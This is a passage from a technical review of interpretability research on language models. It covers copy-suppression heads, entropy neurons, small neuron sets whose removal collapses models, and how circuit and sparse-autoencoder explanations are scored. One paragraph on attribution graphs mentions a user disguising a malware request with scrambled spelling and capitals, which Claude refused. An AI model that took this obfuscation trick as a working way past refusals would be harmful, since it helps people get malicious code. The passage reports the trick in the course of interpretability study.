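The most convincing test removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The researchers kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own logit. They compared the resulting change in the model's predictions, $\overline D_{\text{reduced}}$, with the change from replacing the head's whole direct output with its mean, $\overline D_{\text{mean}}$:

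$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline D_{\text{reduced}}}{\overline D_{\text{mean}}}.$$

The result was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions on which the head matters most.

This explanation of the head's response, effect and mechanism is unusually complete, but it doesn't cover the head's origin. Removing the head's direct effect changes GPT-2 from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may have formed to limit confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues point out that this effect on confidence could equally be a side effect of correcting naive copying. They also can't say exactly when or how strongly the head suppresses a word.

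Copy suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair in the name task, because removing the name-movers leaves less copying to suppress. The backup heads, which work differently, attend less to a name when the name-movers are copying it. Removing the predicted name's direction from their queries hardly changes this, so the signal that controls them must lie mostly in other directions, which have not been identified.

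### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small have large output weights but hardly favour any token over another. Researchers usually find a neuron's effect on the output by multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix, which shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each logit, but this method finds almost nothing for these neurons. Their large weights are probably still useful, because weight decay penalises such weights during training.

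Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that these "entropy neurons" act through the final normalisation. Let $x$ be a token's final vector, $S$ the divisor in the normalisation and $W_U$ the final matrix. The logits are $W_U x/S$, leaving aside constant terms. Suppose a neuron adds a vector $n$ that the final matrix maps to almost zero. The vector gets longer, so the divisor grows to $S'$, and the logits become

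$$\frac{W_U(x+n)}{S'}\approx\frac{S}{S'}\cdot\frac{W_Ux}{S}.$$

Every logit shrinks by the same factor. If three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Doubling the divisor changes the logits to 2, 1 and 0 and the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The tokens stay in the same order, but the probability is spread much more evenly among them.

To test this, the researchers fixed one neuron at its average value and measured how much the loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen at its original value, so the neuron could affect the logits only directly. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

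The weights support the same account. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2-7B.

They also identified the function of one of them, neuron 2,378. GPT-2 becomes very confident about the next token when a passage repeats. They repeated 100-token passages and, during the second copy, capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first. This cut the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%. The neuron therefore reduces the model's confidence on repeated text, which raises the loss slightly when a confident prediction is right and lowers it much more when the prediction is wrong.

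The neuron also depends on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Forcing three of these heads to attend only to the first token, which largely switches them off, brought the neuron's activation close to its level on the first copy of the sequence.

Researchers can identify a related group, called "token frequency neurons", by multiplying neurons' output weights by the final matrix. These neurons move the model's predictions towards or away from how often each word appears in the training text. One in Pythia-410M moves predictions towards those frequencies by suppressing common words, because the model normally predicts common words even more often than they occur. The outlier dimensions in larger Pythia models favour common words, so different components may be pushing the same bias in opposite directions.

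Neither the copy-suppressing head nor the entropy neurons are critical in the way super weights are. Removing the head raises GPT-2's average loss by less than 0.02, and removing an entropy neuron rarely changes the most likely token. Researchers could study the normal behaviour of these components in detail because the rest of the model kept working after they were removed.

### One component with several roles

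A component with a single role may seem to have several because researchers have studied it on several narrow tasks. In GPT-2 small, the copy-suppressing head also looked like an "anti-induction" head, which makes the token that would continue a repeated sequence less likely. It had the highest score of any head in the model on both the name task and sequences of repeated random tokens. Copy suppression explains both results.

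GPT-2 small has only 144 heads for everything it does, so some of them probably serve unrelated purposes. Ablating one of these heads on a single task would reveal only one of its roles. The copy-suppression test avoids this problem by using ordinary text and measuring how much of the head's effect copy suppression leaves unexplained. But the unexplained 23% could come from a second role or from an imperfect description of the main one.

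*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) presents a promising way to separate a neuron's roles by splitting its weights into parts that correspond to different groups of tokens. Removing the part of the input weights that matches a given text almost stops the neuron from firing on that text, while removing a different part has little effect.

A neuron's output weights can also be separated into parts. In a test that prompts a model to put these weights into words, removing one part made its own tokens 87% to 90% less frequent and the other parts' tokens 14% to 24% more frequent. This is good evidence that the parts are distinct, but the test doesn't show how much each one matters when the model reads ordinary text. All the output parts also act at once whenever the neuron fires, whichever input activated it.

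### What scores for automated explanations measure

Labelling every neuron by hand would take too long, so researchers have tried to automate it. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The explanation's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only a little over 1,000 (about 0.3%) had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

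Liu and Deng's newer figure of 26% for features in Gemma-2-9B isn't comparable, because it measures whether the tokens a feature promotes belong together. A model could respond to an obvious category and still use the result in an obscure way.

Correlation is also a bad measure for the components that matter most here. Like a probe, it doesn't account for a neuron's usual level, even if the model depends only on that level, and it is undefined if the activation never varies. A low score is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the neuron has several roles, that the explanation was badly written, or that the neuron responds to something inside the model that has no simple description in the text. For example, it would be hard to infer from a list of passages that a neuron responds when the model is copying and may be too confident.

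### Small sets of neurons that collapse a model

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a model. They added strong random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text, repeated this 100 times, and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set neurons to zero cumulatively in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

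This took between 3 and 45 neurons in each of 21 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Wikipedia perplexity before | Wikipedia perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.18 | 1,760,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
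| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Qwen2.5-32B is a partial exception. Its perplexity rose about fourteenfold, but the search couldn't produce a hundredfold rise even with 1,000 neurons.

The critical neurons lie mainly in the first and last layers, and mostly in the down-projections of the feed-forward blocks. They seem to be a stable property of each model. Tests with sixteen texts in five languages found the same three neurons in one 70-billion-parameter model, although texts shorter than about ten tokens gave inconsistent results in another model. Disabling the seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also ruined Llama-3-70B, raising its perplexity from 4.35 to 33 million.

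As controls, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by activation size, or by gradient size. In the three models they tested with about 70 billion parameters, none of these removals did damage comparable to removing the critical neurons, which reduced scores on seven benchmarks to exactly zero. Some of the benchmarks accepted answers only in a fixed format, and several rejected incoherent text before scoring it, so the zeros mostly show that the models could no longer write coherently.

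The paper also says that masking any one of these neurons does little and that the damage comes suddenly once the whole set is masked, but the published curves don't establish this. Suppose neurons A and B are irrelevant and masking C alone ruins the model. If researchers mask A, then A and B, then all three, perplexity will stay flat and then jump. The curve would look the same if masking any two did little but masking all three ruined the model. Masking C alone would distinguish these cases. Until someone does this for each set, it remains possible that some of the models depend on a single neuron, and that the other neurons are in the set only because they ranked higher.

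### Do these neurons produce massive activations?

The critical neurons may be the ones that feed super weights. Qin and colleagues note that the location is consistent with this, since super weights also lie in early down-projections, but they did not compare coordinates.

The word "neuron" causes some confusion here because in these papers it can mean any output of a weight matrix. An output of a down-projection is the value that a feed-forward block writes to one channel of the residual stream, so it comes after a super weight instead of feeding into it. The better question is whether the critical outputs are massive activations.

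It is also unclear what the paper counts as a neuron. It reports five critical neurons in Llama-3-8B, at a rate of 2.21 per 100 million, which implies a total of about 226 million neurons. Counting each row of the main matrices once gives between one and two million. The paper may count the same unit at different token positions as separate neurons. If so, a "critical neuron" might be a single activation at a single token, which is what a massive activation is.

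Rescaling the critical neurons provides another clue.

| Multiplied by | Llama-3.3-70B perplexity | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 |

Reversing the sign of the neurons' values does far less harm than setting them to zero, so their size seems to matter more than their sign. RMSNorm would produce this pattern because it squares each value before calculating the divisor, so −2,500 shrinks the other channels exactly as much as 2,500 does. But the researchers tried only rescaling and zeroing. Replacing the values with their averages, which settled the question for massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, would be a much better test.

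Ranking neurons by activation size did not easily find the critical ones, which is evidence against the idea that they carry massive activations. However, the ranking may have averaged activations over many tokens, which would hide a value that is enormous at only one.

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct would be a convenient model for directly comparing critical neurons with unusually large activations. Disabling three critical neurons is enough to ruin it, and Subramanian and colleagues have measured the ratio of the largest activations to the average in its down-projections. The ratio was about 41 in layer 2, 52 in layer 3 and 50 in layer 21, compared with 5 to 10 in most of its 24 layers. The critical neurons show a similar pattern of early and late locations.

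Researchers understand the behaviour of at least one such neuron well. Neuron 7,890 in LLaMA2-7B feeds the super weight that writes to channel 2,533. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced why the neuron fires at the first token. Later tokens average the values of many tokens, and an average varies less than the individual values do. (If 100 values vary independently, their average has a tenth of the standard deviation of one.) The first token doesn't average anything, so it keeps its full variability and is the only token that strongly activates the neuron.

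Li and colleagues tested the first step by stopping the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, which turned it into an attention sink. Increasing the difference between the token's attention output and the average also made it a sink, but making the whole output larger did not. Because these interventions changed attention rather than the neuron, they are better evidence of what triggers the neuron than of what the model would lose without it.

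### Four outputs in a vision-language model

The best evidence for a link to massive activations comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts images. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, ranked its neurons by their activations while it described pictures. Setting four outputs of its down-projections to zero raised perplexity on pictures of cars from 2.26 to about 15,300. Zeroing the same four ruined the model for all ten object categories tested, while zeroing equally small random sets had a negligible effect.

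Two of the four outputs are in layer 2 of the language model's 32 layers, and two are in layer 31. The model descends from LLaMA2-7B, which writes massive activations into two channels in layer 2 and cancels them in layer 31. The four outputs probably write and cancel these same activations, since both the layers and the count match, but nobody has compared the channel numbers.

Lu and colleagues had to remove far more down-projection outputs from InstructBLIP, a similar model, than from LLaVA, between 1,000 and 14,400 depending on the category. The different ways they ranked the neurons are a more likely explanation than their suggestion that InstructBLIP is more robust, because its language model descends from Llama-7B, which removing a single weight can ruin. They ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by the gradient. Normalisation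 weakens the gradient at tokens with massive activations, so the second ranking could easily have placed the most important outputs too low.

The parts of the models that process images are much less fragile. LLaVA stopped describing pictures correctly only after the researchers removed 17% to 30% of its vision encoder or 61% to 97% of the outputs of the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. Even then, perplexity rose at most about fivefold, and the model could still write.

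### Critical neurons that a constant can't replace

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a set of neurons, which they call "keystone neurons", that may have a different function. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task, and recorded each neuron's activity while the model answered. They kept the neurons that were among the most active in their block on all four prompts, then set more and more of them to zero until the model failed.

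Removing 30 of the 1,245,184 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B was enough to break the model. In the version trained to follow instructions, removing 90 reduced accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks and raised perplexity on web text from 11.78 to 522. Removing 90 random neurons raised perplexity only to 11.83. Repeating the search with different prompts found mostly the same neurons.

Where Qin and colleagues and Ji and colleagues studied the same model, their sets differ greatly in size.

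| Model | Qin and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 3 | 126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10 | 1,077 |

Smaller sets can also ruin these models. It is unclear whether the larger sets contain the smaller ones or whether each model has several separate weak points.

Ji and colleagues also tried replacing the 90 keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with constants, using either each neuron's average over an answer or its value at the first generated token. Accuracy was zero in both cases, as it was when they removed the neurons. This suggests that the neurons' variation from token to token matters, even though it is small compared with their average level. Replacing massive activations with their averages, by contrast, causes no measurable loss in performance.

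The difference may come partly from how the researchers chose the neurons. They recorded activity only while the model was generating its answer, whereas massive activations usually occur at the first token of the prompt. Neurons that are strongly active at most generated tokens are more like outlier dimensions. The test may also have been too harsh, because a neuron might have one fixed level at punctuation and another at ordinary words, and a single average would be wrong for both. Using a separate average for each kind of token would show whether the model needs more than these fixed levels.

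Perplexity on web text doesn't reflect most of the damage from removing Qwen3-8B's keystone neurons. It rose only from 15.74 to 19.53, compared with 17.15 when random neurons were removed, but accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark. Without its keystone neurons, the model may accumulate errors while it reasons, like DeepSeek-R1 without its super experts.

Keystone neurons also behave differently from super weights in training. Updating only the weights attached to keystone neurons improved mathematics and safety scores more than updating the whole model did, and better preserved other abilities. Training only very large weights in OLMo-1B left the model performing no better than chance. This difference may arise because training a neuron changes a whole row or column of weights together. Researchers do not yet know what keystone neurons compute.

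### Sink heads that a model can spare

Attention heads that attend almost only to the first token are easy to spot, but a model can often work without them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) scored each head by its average attention to the start token, then removed heads one at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing a high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while removing a low-scoring one sometimes changed it noticeably.

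Because redundancy can hide the importance of a single head, the researchers also removed many of the highest-scoring heads together.

| Model | Share removed | Mean accuracy on eight tests | Wikipedia perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.31 → 19.87 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.18 → 13.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.71 → 20.55 |

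Average accuracy stayed higher than with two standard pruning methods, which rank components by their weights or activations. Pruning random heads for comparison would have shown how much of this advantage comes from choosing sink heads and how much from general redundancy.

The sink token is still needed even though the heads are dispensable, because heads that are useful for some texts rely on it when processing others. The safest heads to remove are those that nearly always attend to the sink.

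Even these heads cannot always be removed without harm. Removing 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 71.5% to 66.7% in Gemma-3-12B and from 86.1% to 31.7% in Qwen3-4B. Sok and colleagues had measured attention on MMLU questions, at the first step of the answer. Some heads that are inactive there may become active during a long calculation, just as the Llama 2 head is inactive on Wikipedia text but active on code. Scoring the heads again while the model solves mathematics problems would test this.

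## How is the unexplained part of a model measured?

Researchers usually measure the unexplained part of a model by replacing some of its parts with their explanation and seeing how much the model's behaviour changes. The result depends on the comparison they choose and on what they leave untouched, such as the normalisation steps or the first token. Most of these measures also count a constant as explained, even when nobody knows what the model uses it for.

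### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit of 26 attention heads for the name task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name-movers copy the remaining name to the output.

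"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar prompts that contained three unrelated names. The paper calls a circuit $C$ faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model $M$, so that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small, where $F$ is the average margin in favour of the correct name. The intact model's margin was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the margin.

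A faithful circuit can still leave out components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which means that the circuit and the whole model respond alike when the same components are missing from both. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the difference

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed".

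Suppose head A adds 3 to the margin. Head B is a backup that adds nothing while A works but 2.7 if A is missing. No other head affects the margin.

| Removed | Whole model | Circuit with only A | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, but removing A exposes a difference of 2.7. Adding B to the circuit closes the gap.

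The last criterion, minimality, keeps unnecessary components out. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. Removing B alone changes nothing, but removing it after A lowers the margin from 2.7 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. When Wang and colleagues tested random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role, the circuit looked complete. They then searched for the worst subsets by adding one component at a time, and found differences between the circuit and the full model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. These subsets mixed heads with different roles and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit already included eight backup heads, so GPT-2's response to damage must also involve something else.

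Faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse explanation. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's logit, had a gap of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But the researchers found that it was clearly less complete by removing whole groups of heads.

A faithfulness score also applies only to the prompts used to measure it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for automatically discovered circuits that keep 5% of GPT-2's connections. One circuit, found using prompts that mentioned two people, scored 0.07 on those prompts, −0.41 when the prompts included filler text, and −0.62 when they mentioned three people.

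Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks, normalisation and embeddings in place throughout, so the 87% figure is not the share of GPT-2's computation that the circuit explains. In a separate test, the model could not do the task without the feed-forward blocks that follow the first one.

The heads outside the circuit also continued to supply their average outputs. If later components need a constant from one of these heads, the circuit receives it without including the head. Wang and colleagues used averages partly because later components may rely on them as a bias. This is sensible for tracing how GPT-2 handles names, but a circuit could pass all three tests while depending on a constant from outside it.

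### Reconstruction error and loss recovered

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+e(x),$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $e(x)$ is the error. Training makes the error small while keeping most features at zero. Researchers often report the fraction of variance unexplained,

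$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average activation.

If a channel always equals 50, the autoencoder can store the 50 in $b$ and reproduce the channel perfectly without using any features. The channel then adds nothing to the error, even if the model depends heavily on it.

This measure also treats errors in every direction alike, although a small error in one direction may matter more to the model than a large one in another. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the model and measure the loss. If $L$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $L_{\text{abl}}$ the loss with the activation ablated, the fraction of loss recovered is

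$$1-\frac{L_{\text{SAE}}-L}{L_{\text{abl}}-L}.$$

Suppose the normal loss is 2 nats (the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms), ablating the layer raises it to 7, and inserting the autoencoder's reconstruction instead raises it to 2.1. The autoencoder recovers 98% of the 5 nats that ablation adds, but the remaining 0.1 nats still raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

A small rise in loss can represent a lot of training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) convert loss into the share of the original training compute needed to reach it. In their small language model, a loss 0.13 nats above normal corresponded to about 27% of the compute. They also cite an earlier result for GPT-4, where replacing a single layer's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder raised the loss to a level that would take only 10% of GPT-4's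 training compute to reach.

Massive activations can make the recovered fraction look even better. In LLaMA2-13B, zeroing the two massive activations raised the loss by about 7.1 nats, while setting them to their averages did no harm. An autoencoder tested against zero ablation could therefore recover much of the loss increase just by reproducing two constants. If its other errors raised the loss by 0.5 nats, it would still recover 93% of a 7.1-nat increase. With an ablation that raised the loss by only 2 nats, the same errors would give a recovered fraction of 75%.

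The average loss can also hide changes in the predictions. Suppose the original model gives the correct word and a reasonable alternative a probability of one half each. If the reconstruction moves the alternative's probability to a nonsense word, the loss stays the same. KL divergence would reveal the change because it compares the whole distributions.

### Are the errors random?

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes a result that Wes Gurnee reported earlier that year. Replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised a model's loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that autoencoders make systematically harmful errors.

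When follow-up work compared the reconstruction with a more realistic change, moving the activation along the difference between two real activations, the extra harm disappeared. A random direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions probably has little to do with anything the model uses, so moving the activation along it does little harm and makes the reconstruction look worse by comparison. Autoencoder errors do affect directions that matter to the model, but they don't seem to do more damage than other errors that affect such directions.

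Engels and colleagues studied autoencoder errors, which they call dark matter, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error vector from the activation and tested it on new tokens. Depending on the autoencoder, the map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector. A similar linear fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

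An autoencoder makes the same error whenever it receives the same activation, so the error is always some function of the activation, but a linear function predicts a surprisingly large share of it. Engels and colleagues conclude that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map missed stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, provided that they used about the same number of features per token. Larger autoencoders also tended to make large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. If this pattern continues, adding features will remove only some of the error.

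The researchers trained one new autoencoder on the linearly predictable error and another on the remainder, to test whether the remainder contains undiscovered features. The second autoencoder left more variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, but both fit the idea that the remainder contains fewer ordinary features. The remainder still affects the model's performance, since both parts of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

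A better method of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed its nonlinear part. Autoencoders trained on earlier components predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so one autoencoder can capture some of what another misses.

### Leaving out the first token

Engels and colleagues analysed only tokens after position 200 to remove the effect of position, since earlier work had found that autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. This cutoff is reasonable for studying ordinary errors, but it also excludes most massive activations, which usually occur at the first token or an early delimiter.

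Including the first token creates a different problem, because it can dominate the total squared length. In the earlier example based on LLaMA2-7B, the first token has values of 2,557 and −1,507 in two channels and about 0.4 in the others. Its squared length is about 8.8 million, compared with about 655 for a token with values of about 0.4 in every channel. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the first one would account for about 93% of the total.

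A 1% error in the first token's length would add about 881 to an autoencoder's squared error, more than failing to reconstruct an ordinary token at all. If training includes the first token, much of it may therefore go toward reproducing one nearly constant vector, and an average score may mainly reflect how well the autoencoder does this.

An autoencoder trained without the first token is not trained to reproduce the massive activations, and a test that also omits that token will not detect the failure. The same score could therefore mean very different things depending on which positions the training and the test included. Reporting the first token's error separately would solve this.

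### Features that are almost always active

Training pushes autoencoders to use few features at a time, but some features are active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers weren't sure whether these dense features (or dense latents) reflected the model or were a side effect of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It developed far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features reflect something in the model.

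Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder's features can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

Xiaoqing Sun and colleagues found roles for some dense features. Several track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others, near the end of the model, raise or lower the probability of words that begin with a particular letter. About 40% of the dense features in layer 25 lie partly in directions that have almost no effect on the final matrix's output, and their role is hard to infer from the tokens that activate them or the tokens they promote.

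At least one pair of these features works like the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2. Removing the pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and freezing the divisor in RMSNorm made this effect considerably smaller. But some other features in the same directions barely affected entropy. The researchers speculate that these other features may carry a signal for attention sinks, but they did not test this.

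Some features in the middle layers seem to change meaning from one text to another. The researchers amplified such features while Gemma continued a text, and used another language model to judge which feature of a pair the continuation matched. The judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when it was given examples of the features' activity from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. A list of top-activating examples from many texts would therefore be a poor guide to what such a feature does in any one of them.

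The researchers estimate that they explained less than half of the dense features, and some of their categories describe only a feature's direction. For example, one pair of features in each layer lines up with the direction in which activations vary the most, but the pair's purpose is generally unclear.

An autoencoder's reconstruction score doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the features it uses. A good score also doesn't show that the features are stable. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, when training compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while autoencoders trained from different random starting points still learn different directions.

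### Error nodes in attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to explain how features work together to produce an answer. Their method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network that predicts the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and every later one.

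Replacing the feed-forward blocks of a small 18-layer model with a transcoder of 10 million features preserved the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features.

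These errors can accumulate from layer to layer, so when the researchers study a particular prompt, they measure the error at each layer and token and add it back as an "error node". This guarantees that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

The researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the features, error nodes and input tokens influence one another and the output. An error node can influence later features but has no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there.

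Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. (This completeness is unrelated to the criterion for circuits.)

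Suppose that an output gets 90% of its input from feature A and 10% from errors. Feature A gets 80% from feature B and 20% from errors, and feature B gets 70% from the prompt and 30% from errors. The replacement score is

$$0.9\times0.8\times0.7=0.504.$$

The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1, feature A a weight of 0.9 and feature B a weight of 0.72:

$$\frac{1\times0.9+0.9\times0.8+0.72\times0.7}{1+0.9+0.72}\approx0.81.$$

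The completeness score is much higher than the replacement score because an error at one step affects only that step's share, while in the replacement score the losses multiply along the path.

On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Using a separate transcoder for each layer gave 0.78 and 0.37. Simplifying the graphs, which are too large to read in full, also adds to the unexplained part. On another prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for one with 55 nodes, the default level of simplification.

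Average scores can hide prompts on which the method fails. In one example, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how Claude recognised the request. They say the transcoder probably does worse on prompts unlike its training data.

The graphs also leave out some computation that never appears as an error. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values for the prompt. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks tokens after the letter B. The graph did not show how the model picked out 1945, because that step depended on attention.

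Massive activations act mainly through attention and the normalization divisor. A graph that holds both fixed could have few error nodes and still leave out most of what a massive activation does.

The researchers also compared the effects of changing features in the corrected version and in the original model. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over further layers. They differed much more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect this is because the corrected version doesn't recalculate the normalisation divisors.

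### Decomposing the weights

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey's method explains the weights instead of the activations. Their group, mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, then split each of its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into simple parts:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta .$$

Each part, called a subcomponent, reads one direction $v_c$ from its input and writes one direction $u_c$ to its output. $\Delta$ is the remainder, so the subcomponents and $\Delta$ add up exactly to the original matrix. The method does not cover the embedding or the final matrix.

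A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token. On average, it marks 205 out of about 10,000 as needed. If the estimate is right, removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, should hardly change the output.

| Parts kept | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
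| Needed subcomponents, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The leftover weights in $\Delta$ therefore matter a little, but much more of the loss comes from treating subcomponents as unnecessary on tokens where they still contribute.

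Braun and colleagues also searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They don't expect a good explanation to survive every possible search, because an adversary can exploit random interference from parts that the model isn't using. But they think their decomposition should be more robust than this, and they don't know how much robustness is enough.

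One of their examples shows why such a search is useful. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to raise this to 0.895. They form two pathways, one that carries the information that a princess is female and another that promotes a pronoun in response to "lost". This result alone does not establish that the six explain the prediction.

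But when the researchers searched for a harmful way to combine the six with the subcomponents they had excluded, the probability fell below 0.0005. Some of the excluded subcomponents normally suppress other predictions. A larger set of 150, selected with this kind of search, kept the probability at 0.443. The smaller set is like a faithful but incomplete circuit. It even outperforms the model, which should be a warning, since an explanation should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its preferred answer.

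The method also finds components that behave like constants. One subcomponent, in the attention output of the last layer, seems to act as a bias. On the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the layer's other attention output subcomponents lowered this only to 0.498, but removing this subcomponent as well essentially destroyed the model's performance. The researchers think it only sets the typical size of later activations. Replacing its output with an average would test this.

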